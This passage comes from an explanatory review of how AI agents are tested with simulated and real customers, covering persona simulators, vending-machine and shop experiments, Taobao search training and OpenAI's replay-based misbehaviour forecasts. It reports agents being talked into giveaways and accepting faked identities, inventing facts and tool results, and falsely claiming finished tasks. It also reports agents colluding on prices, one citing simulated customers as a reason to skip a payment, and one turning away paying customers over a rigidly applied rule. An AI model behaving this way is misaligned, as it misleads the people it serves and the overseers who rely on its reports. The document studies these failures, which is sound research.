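error = average distance from each real customer to the nearest simulated one + average distance from each simulated customer to the nearest real one

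coverage = 1 − error / (2 × average distance between real customers), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose there are only two real customers, who average 2 and 12 words per message, and message length is the only measure. If all ten simulated customers average 2 words, they match one real customer exactly but are 10 words away from the other. The error is 5 + 0, and coverage is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. If they all average 7 words, the error is 5 + 5 and coverage falls to 0.5. Coverage reaches 1 only if some average 2 words and the rest average 12. The search maximises a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage, with more weight on coverage as the number of personas grows.

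Broader coverage of user behaviour doesn't make simulated users fully realistic. On general chat tasks drawn from WildChat, the final personas scored 0.990 for human-likeness, about the same as real people (0.989). But they matched how people ask for and give clarification slightly less well than the default simulator did (35.2 out of 100, compared with 36.7).

To check whether the difficult behaviour had simply come from their starting list, the researchers ran the search again from four agreeable behaviours (polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient), and it reached similar scores. They conclude that the search discovers friction from the human data. But the instructions for writing the critique, which were the same in both searches, list "overly cooperative behavior lacking any realistic friction" as a weakness to look for, so some of the friction may have come from those instructions.

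### The customers it produced

One of the final programs varied five behaviours: sending thoughts in short bursts, giving out one fact at a time, typing carelessly, answering only the last question and showing stress. For a task in which Yusuf Hernandez wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zip, it generated personas including an anxious commuter typing with one hand on a crowded train, a meticulous legal clerk and an annoyed retired teacher. The classifier gave the teacher a human-likeness score of 0.975 and the clerk 0.25.

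The teacher's instructions are to "forget" the half zip. If the simulated customer never mentions it, no agent can make the right exchange. So the personas do not always preserve the task, and an agent may score lower with them partly because some requests are impossible to fulfil.

To see whether the customers seemed human, Chopra and colleagues showed people transcripts of shop conversations without telling them who had played the customer. They excluded four of the 20 annotators for failing quality checks, which left results for 87 conversations. The remaining annotators judged the customer to be human in 80.4% of cases with Persona Policies, 46.5% with the default simulator and 80.0% with real people.

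This is a large improvement over the default simulator, but it doesn't mean that the new customers behave just like real ones. Annotators judged whether each customer could be a person, not whether the simulated customers as a group had the right mix of habits. On the four behavioural parts of the User-Sim Index, the new personas raised the average score of the simulator used in this test from 50.8 to 68.3, which closed about half the gap to the average of 87.8 for people.

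### Training two agents and testing them in simulation

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 4 31B on successful τ²-bench conversations. They trained one copy only on conversations with the default simulated customer, and the other on a mixture of those and conversations with the new personas. They used the same amount of data, number of training steps and other settings for both. Because they included only successful conversations, neither agent was trained on tasks that a persona had made impossible.

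They tested both agents on new tasks, along with a copy that had no extra training. The simulated customers were either the default ones or ones instructed to show He and colleagues' four traits. These are the results for training on shop and airline tasks together:

| Agent's training | Default customers | Difficult customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 26.3% |
| Default customers only | 65.0% | 31.7% |
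| Default customers and new personas | 65.0% | 34.1% |

Most of the gain with difficult customers came from training on the default ones. If each of the 60 test tasks ran once for each of the four traits, the three agents succeeded in 63, 76 and 82 of 240 runs, so adding the personas led to six more successes. In tests on shop tasks alone, the difference was again six successes (40 compared with 34, out of 160), five of them with confused customers. Chopra and colleagues report these differences as relative gains of 8% and 17%, which makes them sound larger than they are.

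### The live test

Thirty-six people recruited online then played customers in 30 shop and airline tasks. Each was assigned to chat with both trained agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. They completed 239 chats, 116 with the agent trained on default customers and 123 with the one also trained on the personas.

| | Default customers only | With new personas |
|---|---|---|
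| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Participant reported unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Participant rated the chat easy | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.93 | 4.98 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

Chopra and colleagues advertise a 23% gain in task success. This is a relative gain. The success rate rose by 6.9 percentage points from a baseline of 29.5%, or about seven more successes in every 100 chats. The advertised 45% reduction in unwanted actions is also relative, and the absolute fall is 8.4 percentage points.

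If every chat is treated as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference in success is

1.96 × √(0.295 × 0.705 / 116 + 0.364 × 0.636 / 123) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 points either way. The true effect of adding the personas could therefore be anything from about 5 points worse to 19 points better. The evidence on unwanted actions is a little stronger, but a margin of about 9 points around a difference of 8.4 still just includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6.9 points, the researchers would need roughly 720 chats with each agent.

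The 239 chats were not fully independent, because each of the 36 participants did several and the same tasks came up repeatedly. Some people explain themselves better than others, and some tasks are much harder. Participants used both agents, so comparing the two agents' chats with the same person would remove some of this variation and could narrow the margin of error. But if the agents' relative performance varied a lot from person to person, the result would be less precise than one from 239 independent chats.

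Chopra and colleagues also compared the agents within each task. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about twice as high for the agent trained with the personas (odds ratio 2.06), and its odds of unwanted actions were lower (odds ratio 0.62). They give no confidence intervals for either ratio, so it's unclear whether these differences could be due to chance.

The overall percentages give odds ratios of 1.37 for success and 0.50 for unwanted actions, so comparing within tasks makes the first advantage look larger and the second look smaller. Some change is expected, because the two agents may not have had the same mix of tasks, and because odds ratios within tasks tend to be further from 1 than the overall ratio when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The estimates may also be unstable, since each agent had only about four chats per task.

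The test may have favoured the agent trained with the personas, because the set-up encouraged participants to behave much like those simulated customers. After the agent's replies, participants could see cards suggesting what to do next, usually one cooperative option and one resistant one, such as doubting the agent or withholding a detail. They saw order numbers and similar facts only when the agent asked for them. However, they wrote their own messages and could ignore the cards.

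Slow replies may also have affected the results, because the system ended any chat in which a reply took more than 90 seconds. The number of tool calls per chat had a standard deviation of 19.6 for the agent trained on default customers and 3.9 for the agent trained on more difficult ones. A few of the first agent's chats must have contained a very large number of calls, and some may have timed out. If so, those few chats could account for part of the difference in success. Avoiding them would be a real benefit, but it wouldn't mean that the agent had become better at dealing with difficult people.

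Both agents had trained in simulation, so the live test compares two kinds of rehearsal and can't show whether either agent did better with people than it would have without rehearsal. The copy of Gemma without extra training took part only in the simulated tests. Including it in the live test would have measured how much of the benefit of training in simulation carried over to people.

The live results suggest that difficult simulated customers can give a more realistic estimate of an agent's success rate. The two agents succeeded in 29.5% and 36.4% of chats with people, much closer to their 31.7% and 34.1% with difficult simulated customers than to the 65.0% with default ones. The agreement may be partly coincidental because the mix of tasks differed and the cards encouraged people to be difficult.

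### When part of the reply goes missing

Simulated customers who withhold information make practice harder but may teach an agent very little. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Every User Says It All*, using software that replaced each sentence of a cooperative customer's replies with a marker meaning "inaudible", with a probability of 0%, 20% or 40%. The simulated customer, played by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, didn't know what the agent had missed. This kept the customer's goal, knowledge and manner the same, whereas instructions to be vague might have changed all three.

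The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3.5 agents with and without missing sentences. The agents trained on τ²-bench's shop tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings. The table shows success rates for the larger, 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Replies in training | Shop, complete replies | Shop, 40% masking | Bookings, complete replies | Bookings, 40% masking |
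|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% masking | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training on customer replies with some sentences masked didn't make the agent better at handling such replies. In the shop tasks, its score with complete replies also fell by nearly seven points. Mixing different amounts of masking, or increasing the amount gradually, produced no improvement beyond the normal variation between training runs.

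Simply asking more questions did little to help either. When Bao and colleagues warned the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked for missing information five times as often after a masked reply. With 40% masking, the warning raised the success rate on bookings by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and lowered it by 1.2 points for the agent trained on complete replies. Asking once at the right moment helped much more than asking whenever something was missing, so the agent needed to recognise which missing details mattered.

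The training method may explain part of this. In the usual version of GRPO, the method Suh and colleagues used for their writing assistants, every reply in a conversation gets the same credit or blame. If an attempt fails because a marker happened to hide the customer's travel date, training makes all of the agent's replies in that attempt less likely, including the good ones.

Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, has the agent write a hidden note before each action, listing what the task requires, what is still missing and how it is trying to find out. The software uses these notes to find where the agent was in the same situation in different attempts at the same task. It then gives more credit to the replies that led to better results from there.

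With 40% masking in both training and testing, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 81.5% of bookings after STAGPO and 74.8% after ordinary GRPO. In the shop tasks, the figures were 42.7% and 39.2%. Success rates differed by as much as 6.1 points across three runs of a single training set-up, which is only slightly less than the 6.7-point gain on bookings and more than the 3.5-point gain in the shop tasks.

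These results don't contradict those for Persona Policies. A customer who gives one fact at a time still answers if the agent persists, and Chopra and colleagues' agents learned only from conversations that ended well. In Bao and colleagues' test, agents also had to learn from failures that were partly bad luck. Their agents never talked with real people, and the main experiments used the same simulated customer for training and testing. A real customer might notice that the agent had missed something and repeat it without being asked.

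### Training the simulator before the agent

Phan and colleagues made their simulated user difficult by training it rather than giving it new instructions. The simulator, MIMESIS, first learned to predict people's messages in real conversations with chatbots. It then learned from conversations in which people had also recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. This taught it to write a private thought before each message.

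Finally, MIMESIS used reinforcement learning to practise a range of tasks that involved imitating people. In one, it played a customer talking to a support agent and practised 13 kinds of difficult behaviour that the researchers had identified in real conversations, such as judging the agent by unstated criteria, gradually changing the request, or not answering a clarifying question. Each conversation earned a reward based on whether the behaviour appeared, came at a suitable point, seemed natural and fitted the facts of the case. MIMESIS lost reward if it described the behaviour instead of acting it out.

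The researchers then stopped training the simulator and used it to train the agent. In tests with nine unfamiliar simulators, this agent outscored the one trained with GPT-5.5. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 as the simulator to 4.6 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three of the eight test environments were new to both agents, but not all eight involved customer service.

It isn't clear how much of this advantage came from the difficult behaviour, because MIMESIS also differs from GPT-5.5 in its size, its training on real messages and its private thoughts. To isolate the effect, the researchers would need to train another agent with a version of MIMESIS that wasn't trained on the 13 behaviours.

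Phan and colleagues also used the simulated user's private thoughts as feedback. After a practice conversation, another model read what the simulated user had thought and said in response to each of the agent's messages, and wrote a short note on how the agent could have done better. Training then gave more weight to the words in the original message that the agent would have been more likely to write after seeing the note. This raised the average score across the nine simulators from 29.5 to 31.1. The finished agent works without notes.

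The lack of real people in these tests matters especially for the coaching notes, because MIMESIS generates the thoughts they are based on. If MIMESIS consistently misrepresents why customers become annoyed, the agent will pick up the error from the notes, and tests with other simulators may not reveal it.

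## Shops run in simulation and with real customers

Most conversations with simulated customers end after a few messages, but an agent that runs a shop has to order stock, set prices and pay bills for months, and an early mistake can limit what it can do later. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents and has since put them in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café. The best agents make money in the simulation, but the real businesses have mostly lost money.

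### How the simulated business works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a machine with 12 slots. It can search the web, send emails and check its storage and bank balance. A second agent plays a human helper who stocks the machine, collects the cash and changes the prices. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The first agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has tools for keeping notes.

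The agent buys stock by looking up wholesalers online and emailing them. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes a reply overnight, based on web information about what the company sells. The agent then orders by naming the products, quantities, delivery address and account to charge, and the goods arrive a few days later.

The customers never say anything. For each product, GPT-4o makes up a normal price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Once a day, the software calculates

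sales = normal sales × price effect × effects of weekday, month and weather × effect of variety

and adds some random noise. Suppose a machine normally sells 10 cans a day at $2, and the elasticity is −1.5. At $2.40, which is 20% above the normal price, sales would fall by about 30%, to seven cans. A good range of products raises sales, while too many options can cut them by up to half.

An agent can discover these rules and profit from them. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, worked out that it sold more at weekends. But the normal sales and elasticities are a language model's guesses, and Backlund and Petersson don't compare them with a real machine's sales.

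The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which is its cash, any money still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, OpenAI's o3-mini with $907 and GPT-4o with $335. One person who did the task for five hours reached $844.

This way of scoring favoured agents that gave up. Simulated time advanced only when the agent used a tool, so an agent that stopped acting also stopped paying fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, more than GPT-4o's average, even though GPT-4o sold an average of 258 items per run.

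### How the simulated agents failed

Every model had runs that went wrong, often because the agent tried to stock goods before they arrived. A supplier's email would give a delivery date, and the agent would tell its helper to stock the machine that morning. The helper would report an error because the goods had not come yet. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents never recovered.

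In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then emailed the FBI to report a financial crime because the $2 fee was still leaving its account. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and demanded $30,926.50 within one second. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing that it was moving to the next day without ever calling the tool to do so.

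A full memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. Across the models, the time until the memory was full barely correlated (0.17) with the time until sales stopped.

### Claude's shop in the Anthropic office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a test with Andon Labs in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic staff, on Slack.

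Parts of this shop were still simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this clear to the agent. The main difference from Vending-Bench was the real customers, who could talk to the agent.

Employees persuaded the agent to give them numerous discount codes and free items, ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee had first requested a tungsten cube as a joke. Others then ordered metal cubes, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes to sell at a loss. An employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

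The agent also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and didn't change the price when a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop lost money over the month.

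In one episode, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it was a language model, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

### More machines, newer models and better tools

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, the machines had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

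One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1 as part of a "happy hour". A customer bought 1,000 of these credits for $1,000, and the agent then let the customer pay that $1,000 out of the new credit. Another customer got a $1 price for a Tesla Cybertruck. Separately, people made copies of an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to approve every purchase.

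Agents also made things up to satisfy the people asking. One invented a pricing team and named its four members, and another summarized a safety inspection it had no document for.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes how the office shop did better in its second phase. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had customer records, a web browser, links for collecting payment in advance, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

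According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check both the price and the delivery time before quoting either. Adding a second Claude agent as chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

Trading may have improved partly because staff had grown tired of asking for deals, as Anthropic also reports. New customers soon exploited the agent's old weakness. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that Anthropic lent the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

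### Failures in both settings, and with real people only

The original simulation revealed some of the real problems in advance, particularly those with stock and runaway messages, but it could not have revealed the others in this table.

| Failure | Original simulation | Real businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of stock and orders | Ordered new goods instead of using stored ones; treated late goods as delivered | Forgot earlier orders and bought far too much |
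| Escalating a small problem | Emailed the FBI about a $2 fee | Emailed security about its own identity; called a delayed refund a "nuclear" crisis |
| Giving discounts under pressure | Customers could not speak | Discount codes, free goods and $50 credits for $1 |
| Taking a joke seriously | Customers could not speak | Bulk metal cubes and a $1 Cybertruck |
| Accepting a false identity | No customer had one | MacBooks for $5 |
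| Inventing facts to please a customer | Customers could not ask | An imaginary pricing team and a made-up inspection summary |

The real customers were also unusual, because people who work at AI companies enjoy trying to fool an agent. Andon Labs reports several attempts a day at each site and accepts that this makes the test less realistic. Ordinary office workers would probably haggle less, so these machines are better evidence of which tricks work on an agent than of how often it would meet them.

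### What the second simulation added

Andon Labs drew on its experience with real vending machines when it rebuilt the simulation as *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or change the terms after making an offer, and even honest ones expect the agent to negotiate. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

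The score is now the bank balance after a simulated year. An agent can no longer benefit from staying idle, because $500 covers the daily fee for only 250 days.

The published list of changes to the simulation includes refund demands, but not customers who ask for discounts, place joke orders or pose as someone else. Most of the new pressure comes from suppliers. In the real shops, Andon Labs or its staff handled much of the buying, and customers took advantage of the agent. An agent could therefore learn to bargain hard with suppliers in the new simulation and still give too much away to real customers.

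A competitive version of the simulation puts several agents' vending machines in the same place and lets the agents email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began coordinating prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

### A shop, a café and 15 online businesses

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the first, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* mentions the shop's lack of window displays and surplus of toilet seat covers. The agent hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026). It later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the lateness rule it had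 written, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Slashdot summarised a reporter's September visit under a headline about a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

The second business was a café in Stockholm, run at first by Google's Gemini. By mid-May it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though some of the spending was on setup, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). The agent obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it failed to order bread in time. Willison's note on *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. An Andon Labs employee suspected that the agent's memory no longer included old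 orders, which is the weakness Vending-Bench was designed to test.

The Gemini agent lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

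In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, three of the newest models each invented and ran five online businesses with real customers but no physical premises. All 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and a little over three days to trade, with no human help.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
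|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it applied a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. As in the first Vending-Bench, the scoring favoured an agent that stopped trying. Its $113 lead over second-placed Claude could easily be due to chance, since each model ran only five businesses and one of Claude's, which printed funeral programmes, accounts for half of Claude's losses.

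Three days is very little time to establish a business, so these losses don't show what the same agents would do in a year.

### Whether higher simulated scores meant better trading

Simulated scores have risen quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with an average balance of $15,515, and the best score had been growing by about $822 a month. It is not clear that real results have improved with them. The best evidence of improvement comes from the office shop, where newer Claude models traded better than Sonnet 3.7 had. But the tools, the instructions and the customers' behaviour changed along with the models, and Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the tools and procedures.

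The 2026 businesses suggest the opposite, but they are poor tests of the simulation because they are harder to run. Apart from stock, the only running cost Backlund and Petersson describe for the simulated machine is $2 a day, while a café also has to pay staff. The simulated machine also has a steady supply of customers, whose number depends on the product, price, season and weather. The café's agent had to attract people from the street, and the online businesses found all 12 of their customers through paid advertisements. With fewer than ten purchases a day, a café might not cover its costs even if its agent ordered perfectly.

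Agents may also trade differently when they know they aren't dealing with real people. In an Andon Labs talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Fable 5 cites the fact that its customers are simulated as a reason to skip a payment. Skipping the payment would raise its balance in the simulation, but a real customer might complain or go elsewhere.

None of these comparisons used the same model, tools, products and amount of human help in both settings, so they can't separate the effect of unrealistic customers from the effects of a different model, better software or a bad location. To isolate the effect of unrealistic customers, Andon Labs could run the same agent in simulation and in a real shop, and record a forecast of each month's profit before the real shop opens. Several shops would be better than one, because a single shop's profit depends heavily on luck and location.

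According to ZenML, Andon Labs makes "digital clones" by copying the state of a real business into a simulation and running it from there. The agent starts with the shop's real stock and history, and the developers can repeat the same week many times, but the results still depend on simulated customers.

### A live test at Taobao

Years earlier, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) at Nanjing University and Alibaba had made a more controlled comparison for a much narrower task, choosing which products to show when someone searches Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In *Virtual-Taobao*, they trained a search policy on simulated customers, then tested it on live traffic.

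The researchers first let a random policy serve part of the site's real traffic and collected about 400 million records. Because the policy chose at random, the records included customers' responses to results that the site wouldn't normally give them. The researchers then built the simulation in two parts.

The first part generates customers together with their search requests. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates customers and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The first is trained to produce customers that the second classifies as real. Without further constraints, it tended to produce only the most common kinds of customer. The researchers therefore also rewarded it for variety and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalise it when its mix of customer types differed from the real mix.

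The second part decides how each customer behaves. After seeing a page of results, a simulated customer can buy something, turn to the next page or leave. Another network compares these choices with the real records, and the simulated customer earns a reward when the network has trouble telling them apart. The researchers trained an imitation of the search engine at the same time, so the customers would learn to respond to a changing engine instead of a fixed one.

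The search policy was then trained on these simulated customers by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each purchase and 0 otherwise. Like the writing assistants trained on role-played users, it could over-fit to the simulation, especially by choosing actions unlike those in the records, for which the simulation was least accurate.

Each action is a list of numbers, which the researchers treat as a vector a with length ‖a‖. Most actions in the records were short. The researchers therefore reduced the reward r for long ones:

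r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

With ρ set to 1 and μ to 0.01, a purchase after an action of length 0.01 or less earned the full reward of 1, while a purchase after an action of length 1.01 earned only 0.5. The policy could still choose a long action, but only if that action sold much more. This penalty may cause the policy to miss a real improvement that lies far from past behaviour.

In live tests, the policy trained with this constraint always sold more than the one trained without it, by both value and number of goods. Both were trained in the same simulation, so this is direct evidence that the constraint helped with real customers.

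Shi and colleagues also compared the constrained policy with two policies trained on the same records without a simulation. One learned to copy actions that had come before purchases. The other learned to copy these and to avoid actions that had not led to a purchase. With real customers, 9.6% and 9.8% of pages led to a purchase under these two policies, compared with 10.1% under the constrained policy, which also brought in more than 2% more revenue.

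On a site of Taobao's size, 2% is a lot of money. But the paper gives no margin of error for the gain and doesn't compare the new policy with Taobao's usual search engine. The result shows that the simulation made better use of the records than simple copying did, which is easier than beating a system that engineers had tuned for years.

The simulation also only had to predict which of three ways a customer would respond to a page of results, and the researchers had hundreds of millions of examples to learn from. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises it for leaving out specific products and for simulating customers whose next move doesn't depend on what the policy has just done. Shi and colleagues describe a customer who does react to the page, but who keeps the same characteristics and the same request after turning to the next one. A real shopper might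 see something on the first page and start looking for that instead.

Customers' habits also change. Shi and colleagues trained a policy in a simulation built from one day's records and tested it in others built from records made a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random choices shrank as the records got later. When they built the training simulation by copying customers' recorded choices directly, the policy did worse than random after a month. Developers who train an agent this way need to keep rebuilding the simulation from fresh records.

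## Forecasting a new model's misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests new ChatGPT models with a method called Deployment Simulation. It takes real conversations with the current model, has the unreleased model write one new reply in each, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. Because the method has no simulated users, it doesn't need to predict how real ones would respond, as Shi and colleagues' simulated shoppers had to when shown a new page of results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made this way with the rates later measured in real traffic. The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, but for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming that it would behave like the previous model.

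### One new reply per conversation

A forecast has five steps:

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model reads each shortened conversation and writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
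4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and settle the instructions for an automatic grader for each kind. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for the cheapest train to Leeds and then wrote, "Are you sure?" The old model checked again and said yes. The researchers delete that answer and have the new model write its own. A grader flags the new reply if it claims to have checked the fares without doing so. The replay ends after that reply, so nobody has to guess what the user would have said next.

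Replaying real conversations avoids the faults of simulated users, because real people wrote every user message the new model reads, including the terse, confused and angry ones. But the method can't show what happens after the new model's reply. If the researchers had cut Yusuf Rossi's conversation after Rossi confirmed the keyboard, they would have seen the agent call the exchange tool, but not the request about the thermostat that turned the call into a failure. The method is therefore better for detecting faults that a grader can recognise in a single reply, such as a lie about a tool, than for measuring whether an agent completes a long task. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve their estimates.

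A short formula shows what the forecast assumes. Let h be a conversation up to a user's message, and q(h) the chance that the new model's reply to it misbehaves. If D(h) is the share of conversations that look like h, then

misbehaviour rate = Σ D(h) × q(h)

The forecast uses the mix of requests (D) in the old model's conversations, but the real rate depends on the mix in the new model's. Suppose the new model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies to ordinary questions and 100 of every 100,000 replies that need a web search. If 10% of replies in the old conversations need a search, the forecast is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 per 100,000. If that share rises to 20% with the new model, the real rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 per 100,000. The forecast can also be wrong because the model behaves differently in the replay than in the live product, which changes its misbehaviour rate for each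 kind of request (q).

### The test on GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in private before they reply. The researchers made forecasts for the last three releases, but those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strictest test.

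They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. Most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before it first looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, the team found two mistakes in the simpler methods it was using for comparison. Correcting them made the simulation look worse relative to those methods.

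The table gives eight of the 20 forecasts that Williams and colleagues published, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished a task it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
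| Produces forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Produces hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The clearest success was the forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple, as it did. A developer who had seen this forecast before the release could have tried to fix the problem first. The simulation also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

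### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

OpenAI already tested models on real conversations chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these difficult prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. But if a new model fails more of these prompts than the old one did, it may also misbehave more in live use.

Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of forbidden content across the three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven.

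This makes the prompts look somewhat worse than they were. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so they couldn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten and the prompts in seven. The simulation's successes on extremism depend on very few replies. For GPT-5.4, it predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of one reply in 200,000. When the real change was smaller than 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than chance (8 of 14 for the simulation and 9 of 14 for the prompts).

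The simulation can correctly predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common even when its rates are wrong, because the researchers compare simulated rates for both the old and new models. An error that affects both rates equally cancels out. The actual rate of harassment rose from 32.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 70.4 with GPT-5.1. The simulated rates were 27.5 and 38.6, so the simulation predicted the rise but greatly underestimated it.

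The researchers turned scores on the difficult prompts into forecast rates by fitting a line to the three earlier models' results for each kind of content. The simulation was more accurate than these forecasts for six of the nine kinds. Its advantage was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but only in an analysis the researchers corrected after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat it as confirmed. Difficult prompts can mislead, as they did for non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt on that subject, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The simulation predicted 12.0.

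### The comparison with "no change"

A developer can also forecast without simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. The researchers had registered a prediction that their method would beat this baseline, but it did not.

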